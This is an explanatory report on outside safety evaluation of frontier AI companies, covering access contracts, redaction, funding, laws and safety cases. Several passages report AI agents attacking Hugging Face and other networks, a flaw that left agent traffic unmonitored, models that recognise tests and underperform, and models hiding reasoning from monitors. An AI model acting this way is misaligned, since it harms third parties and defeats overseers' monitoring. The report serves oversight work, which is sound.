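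Anonymous sources are weak evidence of what each side demanded on a particular day, but other evidence supports their general account. Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and Anthropic confirmed that it wants to approve reports by newcomers.

A company that wants to keep secrets may not be hiding danger. Anthropic said it redacted material from METR's October assessment because the material could speed up other developers. If that is true, publishing it might increase the risks that METR was trying to assess. But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to withhold it, and readers cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

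Companies' reluctance to grant access can also affect what evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research said that when they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They stood by their findings, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften the wording, even if the company doesn't ask.

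#### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offered assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

The terms are narrower than Altman's wording suggested. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could keep the public from learning about the kind of model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The full findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which helps oversee the company.

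Assessors also have limited contact with employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

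Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. thezvi is more positive. He welcomes the choice of credible evaluators and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

The programme offers more than OpenAI had offered before but less than it had promised. This is consistent with a company that gains something from outside scrutiny but would be badly harmed if it lost control of the process.

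### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

The fired researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual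 property.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter say the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

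OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute. Working with evaluators can lead to real breaches of confidentiality if its account is right, but if the researchers are right, OpenAI punished the kind of cooperation that an outside investigation needs. Either way, employees have learned that contact with evaluators can put their jobs at risk, and the rules may not be clear enough to protect them. In an open letter quoted by The Indian Express, all three researchers said they were concerned that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid. CNBC (2026) reports that Balesni also wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Both statements come from the fired researchers' side of the dispute.

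The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. Still, an evaluator whose access depends on approved employees has to rely on people who know what happened to Korbak.

### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

A company that expected to benefit from outside scrutiny could commit to it in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

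Many of the commitments leave the decision to the company. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. Charnock and colleagues quote similar wording on outside evaluation:

- Anthropic says internal staff will conduct evaluations, with external parties doing so "as appropriate".
- OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible".
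- Google DeepMind says it includes external evaluations "as appropriate".

A company could skip outside evaluation of a particular model without clearly breaking any of these promises. The quoted sentences also include no promise of non-interference, which would let evaluators choose their own methods and publish without the company's consent.

The ratings also show weak commitments to scrutiny inside the company. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. A company that adopted the best governance practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. Missing science cannot be the main reason for this gap, because other companies have already made the stronger commitments. Some of the gap may reflect inexperience, and weak incentives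 could plausibly explain the rest.

The study rates documents, so a low score does not prove bad conduct. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked on outside testing with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. This was more than its framework required. But a company that keeps its promises vague can later stop such work without breaking them. California's law may encourage vagueness, since the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework.

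### What the company stands to gain

The most direct benefit of granting access is that a company learns of faults early. During three weeks at Anthropic in March, a METR employee found that changing a single setting caused the company to misclassify traffic from its internal agents, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Fixing such a fault before an agent exploits it takes far less work than investigating an attack afterwards.

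Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face incident "temporarily slowed model development" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". California has also sued the company. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He has yet to prove this in court, but the case may already have changed how developers estimate the share of future harm they would bear.

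The threat of lawsuits can make companies either more or less willing to grant access. If courts make developers pay for more of the damage they cause, developers have more reason to prevent it. But an outside report that lists a company's faults also becomes a greater legal risk to keep on file.

Customers, insurers and investors could give companies more reason to grant access. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that large customers may demand audits before buying a model, and insurers may demand them before covering a company that depends on one. Investors may want the same assurance, especially if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Shareholders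 could then sue a company that had not hired auditors if an accident caused its share price to collapse.

These pressures make economic sense, but they are mostly predictions. Brundage runs an organisation that campaigns for audits, and one of its donors is an insurer that writes AI standards. Kahn's article gives no example of an insurer refusing to cover a leading developer for lack of an audit. Investors may also care more about a developer's next model than about a report on its previous one.

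Only some of the benefits of granting access depend on evaluators being free to publish. A company can find and repair faults with the help of outsiders who never publish anything. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire comes close to this, since Goodfire's findings will be read mainly by OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of its findings. But to win the trust of customers or investors, a company needs an evaluator who could have published bad news.

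This difference explains much of the companies' conduct in 2026. They gave evaluators access, which helps companies find faults, but bargained hard over what the evaluators could say. Bengio's claim is therefore most accurate about publication. Companies have stronger incentives than the claim suggests to grant access that mainly helps them improve their own systems, particularly after an expensive accident.

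Public pressure only partly explains why companies grant access, because Anthropic hosted METR's pilot in March, months before the summer's disclosures. But that pilot involved one evaluator and part of the monitoring system, and the broader promises came only after the Hugging Face attack. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. If he is right, the access will last only as long as Anthropic thinks it worthwhile. The promises would face a harder test if, in a year without a major incident, an evaluator with employee-like access wanted to publish a finding that could delay a profitable release.

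## Contracts, funding and laws that secure access and independence

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily give outside evaluators access, and no law stops them from withdrawing it. A contract gives evaluators some protection once the work has begun, but less if they need the company's money, and none if the company refuses to sign. Lasting access therefore also depends on who funds the evaluators and what the law requires.

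### Terms to settle before the work starts

Most of the options in this table come from Charnock and colleagues, who drew on banking, nuclear power and other industries with on-site inspections.

| Term | Options, from weakest to strongest | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One incident or system; a list of questions; a list plus the right to follow relevant leads | Evaluators find something important but have no mandate to pursue it |
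| Right to information | Documents the company picks; an agreed list; the same access as staff who do similar work | The company narrows access when the results look bad |
| Reasons for refusal | None; a reason given to the evaluators; a reason they may publish | Nobody can distinguish protection of secrets from concealment |
| Control of methods | The company's tests; jointly agreed tests; the evaluators' own tests, within safety limits | The evaluators inherit the company's blind spots |
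| Redaction | Any non-public information; fixed categories; fixed categories, with a notice of important cuts | The company removes bad news by calling it confidential |
| Publication | Nothing; a notice that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | The public cannot judge the findings or the company's response |
| Escalation | None; a senior safety officer; the board; a government body | A serious finding stays with the team that caused the problem |
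| Legal protection | None; a promise not to sue; the same promise plus whistleblower protection | Evaluators test less aggressively because they fear a lawsuit |
| Later employment | No limits; disclosure; a waiting period | An evaluator goes easy on a future employer |

#### Scope and information

The Hugging Face investigators had no mandate to follow up a promising lead about how OpenAI had trained its agents. To avoid this problem, Charnock and colleagues suggest a standing procedure for requesting more access, under which the company grants any relevant request unless it has a specific reason to refuse.

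A company could still delay answering a request instead of refusing it. A ten-day wait uses up half of a 20-day test, so the contract needs a deadline for replies. Evaluators should also be free to list refused requests in their report, at least by subject, so that readers know what went unexamined.

Companies can show outsiders more if they limit what outsiders can take away. In American patent cases, the opposing side's experts read secret source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office. They cannot take copies, and someone logs every inspection. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's systems. AI companies could copy these arrangements, but evaluators will find it hard to stay independent if the company controls their notes. A neutral third party could hold the notes instead.

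Evaluators also learn from talking with company employees. Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI says its assessors can ask it for a statement about something they learned informally. The statement gives them a source to cite, but OpenAI chooses the wording, so evaluators should be able to report any disagreement.

#### Methods

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's. Otherwise, the audit can repeat a flaw in the company's tests.

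The company can reasonably limit tests that would disrupt its work. For example, attacking a live monitoring system may set off false alarms. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling the evaluator's traffic so that staff can filter the alarms out. But if staff ignore labelled alerts, the test cannot show how they would respond to a real attack. It would be better for one senior employee to hold the list of planned attacks while everyone else handles the alerts as usual.

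#### Redaction and publication

Announcing only that a review took place can mislead people, because they may assume that the company did well. A summary gives readers the conclusions. A detailed report also lets them check the reasoning, but the company and the reviewer may take longer to agree on what to redact.

Some redaction is justified, but evaluators need to know the rules in advance. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions to METR's October assessment but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He said the study began well before Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and was separate from that commitment. This may explain why the study's redaction rules were broader than those Anthropic announced for METR's embedded team.

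A good redaction clause lists the categories of information that may be removed and rules out cuts made only because a finding is unfavourable. It also lets evaluators say whether a cut affects their conclusions. The company should have a fixed period to correct factual errors and should then publish its own response, including which recommendations it will adopt and by when.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block a review's findings but not the announcement of its purpose and dates. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the reports that matter most. If a contract includes such a clause, the parties should announce the review when it starts. A missing report would then be a warning sign, since the company would have little reason to block a favorable one.

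#### Escalation

METR's public report on its March pilot at Anthropic describes no formal escalation process. When METR found a bug that had left some agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. An informal arrangement works well when the company agrees that there is a problem, but a formal process is for cases where the company disagrees or where a fix would delay a profitable model.

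Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators first raise concerns with a senior employee who is formally responsible for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, the evaluators would report to a government body. The evaluators and the company would need to agree on the thresholds and deadlines for escalation beforehand, because a company facing a costly repair has a reason to call the problem minor.

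Companies may be less willing to sign contracts that include the right to go to a government, so Charnock and colleagues treat this right as an extension of their basic recommendations. It will probably remain rare until a law requires it.

#### Legal protection

In March 2024, researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith. According to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*, the terms of service of popular models often prohibited research into their vulnerabilities. A company could also close a researcher's account, with no formal way to appeal. At an October 2024 workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy helped organise, many speakers supported legal and technical *safe harbours*, which protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account closures.

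Embedded evaluators can write a safe harbour into their contract, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The protection ends if the evaluators exceed that scope. The promise binds only the company, so if a model under test broke into someone else's network, as Anthropic's models did, the network's owner could still sue.

If a court orders evaluators to hand over their records, the contract can require them to warn the company, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The confidentiality clause also needs an exception for whistleblowing, so that an evaluator can tell the authorities about a serious danger if the agreed reporting route fails.

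#### Later employment

In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Senior audit staff face a similar restriction on taking senior financial jobs at a former client. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods both for auditors joining a developer and for people leaving a developer to become auditors.

These rules reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they make it harder to recruit in a small field. Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, and put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. A workable compromise is to require a waiting period for the people who lead an assessment, and to require the other assessors to disclose their conflicts.

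Evaluators who stay at one company for years can also become too friendly with its staff. Rotating them would help, but each replacement has to learn the company's systems. If there are too few evaluators to rotate, colleagues who do not work at the company can review the findings.

### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator who relies on a company's fee has a reason to keep that company happy, even if the payment does not formally depend on the result.

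| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the company | The money grows with the amount of work | The company can take its business to a gentler evaluator |
| The evaluator's own funds, mostly donations | The company cannot stop the payments | Donations are unpredictable, and donors may have interests of their own |
| A pool that several companies pay into | No single company pays its own evaluator | The companies may control the pool together |
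| The state | The evaluator does not need commercial clients | Budgets and priorities can change with the government |

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published the letter as a set of minimum conditions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it asks that evaluators:

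- not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies;
- have no other significant commercial business with them;
- accept no payment or reward that depends on the findings.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the forum's conditions also require full editorial control and the disclosure of conflicts. The conditions don't forbid a company to pay a fixed fee, which makes them easier to meet. But they don't resolve the issue of repeat business, since an evaluator paid a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract.

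Pooled funding could reduce that pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because donations are too small and unpredictable to support the field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. That could help the fund start quickly, but the companies should not run it, because they would then still be choosing their own evaluators, only as a group.

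The sums need not be large. If ten companies had average annual revenue of $10 billion, a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $100 million a year.

Who chooses an evaluator matters as much as who pays it, because even evaluators with their own money depend on the company for access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic had no fee to cut, but it could have declined to invite METR next time.

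### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors' work depends on who chooses and pays them comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to submit regular environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

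The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was about 59%. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and plants in the reformed system cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

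The old system in Gujarat resembles letting a developer pick and pay its own evaluator, so the experiment is a good reason to distrust that arrangement. The size of the improvement probably does not carry over to AI. An engineer can measure chimney emissions against a legal limit and a second engineer can repeat the measurement, but no comparable instrument exists for testing whether a model would deceive its users. The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants for high readings, whereas a developer that volunteers for an assessment may face no penalty for a bad result.

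The experiment also tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much a pool would achieve if companies still chose their evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult in a field with so few evaluators.

The practice of repeating measurements is easier to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random tenth of the tasks or reread a random tenth of the transcripts. Even an evaluator paid by the developer would then know that someone might catch a mistake in the developer's favor. This works best for tests with clear results, because two honest evaluators could still disagree about whether a company's monitoring is adequate.

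### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day as the open letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Faculty will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

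Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, citing the work's urgency, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

| Condition in the open letter | Accenture |
|---|---|
| No ownership or governance by a frontier AI company | Appears to meet it |
| No other significant commercial business with one | Appears to fail it, because of the joint business group |
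| No payment that depends on the findings | No public sign of such a payment |

Anthropic's October statement uses a different test, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a very large consulting firm with many other clients, so it could probably afford to lose Anthropic's fees. It may therefore pass Anthropic's test but fail the forum's.

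The forum's test fits this case better. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, and a damaging report on Claude could hurt sales that it pursues jointly with Anthropic. Paying for the evaluation from a pooled fund would solve only part of the problem, because Accenture would still have an interest in those sales.

None of this shows that Accenture will write a dishonest report. Its knowledge of how businesses use AI could help it notice dangers that a research group would miss. The arrangement is also non-exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. But readers should give a favourable Accenture report less weight until an evaluator without such ties has checked its main conclusions. Accenture could help by publishing how much business it does with Anthropic and keeping the evaluation staff's pay and promotion separate from that business.

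### What the law requires

In some industries, a company cannot operate without admitting inspectors. American slaughterhouses may not process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, and at least two resident inspectors work at each nuclear power plant. AI developers face much weaker rules.

| Rule | Who is bound, and from when | Access it secures | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
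| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 101 | Providers of general-purpose models; fines possible from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable | Access for the Commission or experts it appoints | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that have signed it; published in July 2025 | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | The company has to show in another way that it complies with the Act |
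| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million; from January 2028 | A yearly compliance audit by a third party | The company breaks state law |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue; from January 2026 | None for private evaluators | No penalty for turning an evaluator away |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers; from January 2027 | None for private evaluators | No penalty for turning an evaluator away |
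| White House accord | Companies that signed it in September 2026 | A pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |

#### The European rules

Only the EU's AI Act gives a public authority, the European Commission, a clear power to demand access to a model. The Commission can use it when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most capable models. An independent evaluator gains access under this power only if the Commission appoints it. Future of Life Institute (2026), citing a draft regulation on how the Commission will conduct proceedings under the Act, points out that outside evaluators usually cannot examine a model's activations, gradients or weights. If the Commission settled for the same access, its evidence would be weak despite its strong legal power.

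Companies that sign the Code of Practice can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when a company shows that its model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The second is when a company cannot find a suitable evaluator, provided it searched early and allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code requires outside evaluators to be "qualified" and "independent", but both words still need firmer definitions. In June 2026, the European Commission invited experts to an online workshop on what the two terms should require (*Call for participants*, 2026). Until the Commission decides, a company has some room to argue that a business partner counts as independent.

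#### The American state laws

Illinois has the strongest AI audit law in the United States, SB 315, which requires an annual compliance audit. Large developers must also publish how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the precautions against them.

The audit checks compliance with the law's requirements, so its value depends partly on how specific the company's published framework is. An auditor can find that a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate" only if the company did something extreme. The company also hires its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. Illinois could reduce both problems by setting minimum content for the frameworks and checking a random sample of the audits.

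California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and say how they use third parties. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company can comply without inviting an outside evaluator. But the state can fine it for breaking its own framework, so a specific promise of outside evaluation would become enforceable. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

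California legislators have proposed two other approaches. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, rewarding developers who accepted this scrutiny with a partial defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report an auditor's misconduct, which would help customers recognise bad auditors. Neither bill would by itself give an evaluator the right to enter an unwilling company.

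#### The White House accord

The accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled how evaluators would be funded, what access they would have, or whom they would report to. A company could arguably keep the pledge by hiring one evaluator for one narrow test.

OpenAI says that its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. He worries that the company is retreating to the accord's weaker commitment. A voluntary minimum can make this easier, because a company that has promised more can still say it has complied by meeting the minimum.

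### The case for mandatory audits, and the objections

The main argument for a legal duty is that it applies to every competitor, so a careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for going first. Charnock and colleagues also warn that companies may time voluntary reviews for when they expect good results. A fixed schedule would prevent that.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, puts the responsibility on companies, saying they should not release a product if they are not confident it is safe, according to ITPro. This standard does not cover harm from models that a company uses only internally. It also assumes that the company's confidence is well founded, which an outside audit would check.

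#### Box-ticking

An auditor with a fixed checklist can confirm that a monitoring policy exists without checking whether the monitoring works. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists this as one of the field's most urgent problems. It recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of the body's standards.

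Such a body would help only if it examined the auditors' work itself. For example, it could plant known faults in a test system and see which auditors find them. This would measure how many faults an auditor misses, even one whose paperwork is perfect. Lawmakers can also require auditors to look for dangers beyond the checklist and report anything serious.

#### Too few auditors

An audit requirement that takes effect before there are enough evaluators would either delay models or push companies towards weak audits. Weak audits seem more likely, because consulting firms can expand quickly and companies would need somebody to sign off. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes tiered accreditation with specialist endorsements, so that a firm qualified to check information security would need a separate endorsement to assess biological risks.

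Waiting for the supply of auditors to grow before requiring audits may not work, because evaluators have little reason to train dozens of specialists for contracts that companies can cancel. Illinois's start date of 2028 gives evaluators time to hire and some assurance of future work. A legislator could also begin with the few largest developers and add others as more auditors qualify.

#### Standards fixed too early

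Test methods go out of date quickly. Some benchmarks are already saturated, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. A statute that named a particular benchmark could force companies to keep running it long after it stopped being useful.

This objection is a strong reason to keep test methods out of a law, but it has little force against legislating for access, because the need to see internal records, publish without a veto and disclose conflicts of interest does not change with each model. A legislature could set those requirements in law and leave the test methods to a body that revises them every few months. It could also start smaller, by requiring any developer that refuses access to a qualified evaluator to give the regulator its reasons in writing within, say, ten business days.

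## Combining the evidence into one judgement

By the end of an assessment, the company may have hundreds of pages of test results, an outside review, an audit and a risk model. Someone has to turn these into a decision. Safety-critical industries have long used a *safety case* for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

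Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The model might try, but controls would stop it.
- The model could cause a catastrophe but is trustworthy enough not to.
- For much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge the model safe.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability needs little evidence beyond capability tests, but it fails once the model gains that ability. The company then has to show that its controls work or that the model behaves well, which is harder. Anthropic had already reached that point on cyberattacks with Claude Opus 5.5.

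### From a claim to a signature

The procedure has five steps:

1. State the claim to be decided, including the version of the model, its users, its safeguards, the period and the acceptable level of risk.
2. List what would make the claim false.
3. Attach each piece of evidence to the step of the risk model it bears on.
4. Mark what nobody examined.
5. Decide who signs.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A company therefore cannot finish arguing that its system is safe enough until it has decided how much risk it would accept. Ziosi and colleagues place that decision in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks.

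The claim also needs a boundary between the system and its environment. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers usually define the system as the parts its designer controls. If they draw the boundary too tightly, they overlook risks that are their responsibility, while drawing it too widely makes them answer for things they cannot change. For an AI model, the boundary should include the company's own test environment, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from such an environment.

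Long adds that engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use, not from adversaries. A safety case about cyberattacks has to cover adversaries too.

Assessors should list what would make the claim false before they see the results. Otherwise, they may remember only the objections they can answer. Attaching evidence to particular steps also helps, because it keeps an impressive result for one step from hiding a missing result for another. For example, a model's refusal rate is evidence about whether attackers can get help, but not about how useful that help would be.

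The person who signs the judgement must have the authority to stop the release. Outside evaluators can sign for the facts they checked, but someone who will be accountable for the consequences must decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### A safety case for the network-attack model

In the invented example of a network attack, the company accepts at most $60 million of expected damage a year. It might claim: "For the next six months, paying customers can use this version, with its classifiers on, without raising expected damage from this kind of attack above $60 million a year."

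If the safeguards held against all 60 groups, expected damage would be $45 million a year. The model's help doubles it, by raising the attackers' success at the middle step from 20% to 40%. If *q* is the share of groups that get past the safeguards, the expected damage is:

*R = $45 million + $45 million × q*

Even at *q* = 0, the damage is well above the original $20 million, because the analysts cautiously assume that the release leads to more attacks, and costlier ones, whether or not the safeguards hold. The damage stays within the limit only if the safeguards stop at least two-thirds of the groups.

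| Supporting claim | What would make it false | Evidence (invented) | Not examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 60 groups try, six times a year each | The model attracts groups that have never tried this kind of attack | Incident records and expert estimates | State agencies |
| The model raises the middle step to no more than 40% | Better elicitation produces a higher success rate | Company tests, with a third party repeating the main ones | Tools that came out after the tests |
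| No more than one group in three gets past the safeguards | Someone publishes a working jailbreak | Two of ten outside specialists got past them in a week | How quickly a jailbreak would spread |
| The safeguards are on for every customer | Some accounts have exemptions | An audit of a random sample of accounts | Accounts that belong to business partners |

Two successes among ten specialists suggest that *q* is 20%, which gives expected damage of $54 million. But the 95% confidence interval for *q* runs from about 3% to 56%, so the expected damage could be anywhere from $46 million to $70 million. The company therefore can't claim with much confidence that it is within the limit.

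The company could test with more people. If 12 of 60 specialists got through, the upper end would fall just below $60 million. This assumes that the specialists have about the same skill and time as real attackers, and that attackers work separately. If one group published its jailbreak, every group could use it, and the damage would rise to $90 million. More testing cannot remove that risk, so the company needs a way to detect and block a public jailbreak quickly.

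On this evidence, the person who signs should refuse the broad release and consider a narrower one, such as a release to vetted customers. The narrower release would require a new claim with its own evidence. The company would also need separate claims about theft of the weights and about attacks that the model starts by itself, because the table covers neither.

### Why the errors have to differ

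The third-party tests in the table should make the company more confident only if they would have caught something its own tests missed.

Suppose analysts put the probability that a model has a dangerous capability at 20%. A test misses the capability 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is:

*(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%*

For example, among 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and the test would miss 60 of them. The 800 harmless models would also pass, so 60 of the 860 models with clean results would be dangerous. The value of a second clean result depends on how many of those 60 the second test would catch.

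| Second test | Dangerous models that pass both | Probability after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, also missing 30% | 18 | 2.2% |
| Misses 80% of the models the first test missed | 48 | 5.7% |
| Same blind spot | 60 | 7% |

The difference can change the decision to release a model. If the capability would cause $1 billion of expected damage a year, a 7% chance that the model has it means about $70 million of expected damage a year, and a 2.2% chance means about $22 million. With a limit of $60 million, a company that mistook a repeated test for an independent one would use the lower figure and release a model it should have held back.

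Two organisations can easily miss the same problem. They may use the same public benchmark, the same faulty tool or the same AI model as a judge. A model that recognises tests may also deliberately underperform in both sets of tests. How the evaluators got their results therefore matters more than whether they work for different organisations.

The assessment that Apollo Research agreed on with OpenAI has a better design. According to thezvi, it covers training incentives and internal use, and also whether strong tests and red-teaming bring out subversion and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind the subversion.

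A model that behaved well only in tests might still leave traces of bad behaviour in the training records or logs of internal use. But these sources of evidence are not fully independent. If models learned to hide their reasoning, both the tests and the monitoring of internal use might miss bad behaviour, and two reassuring findings would be wrong for the same reason.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole task before it restored limited access.

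Evaluators can measure how much the two tests' misses overlap by running both on models in which they have planted a hidden dangerous ability. The share of these abilities that each test misses replaces the assumed 30%, and the share that both miss shows how much the second test adds to the first. Planted abilities may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured miss rates are probably too low. Without this measurement, the cautious assumption is that similar tests miss the same abilities.

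### When results disagree

Suppose one test raises an alarm and another finds nothing. If the first test never raises false alarms, the capability is present. Now suppose each test misses 30% of dangers and raises false alarms 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the probability that the capability is present was 20% before the tests, it rises to just over half. The alarm outweighs the negative result because the miss rate is much higher than the false alarm rate.

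When two teams' results disagree, assessors should look for the cause before they combine the scores. The teams may have tested different versions of the model, used different tools or left different safeguards on. Reading the transcripts often settles whether a success was genuine. If the cause is still unknown when the decision is due, the company should act on the result that indicates greater danger or release the model to fewer people.

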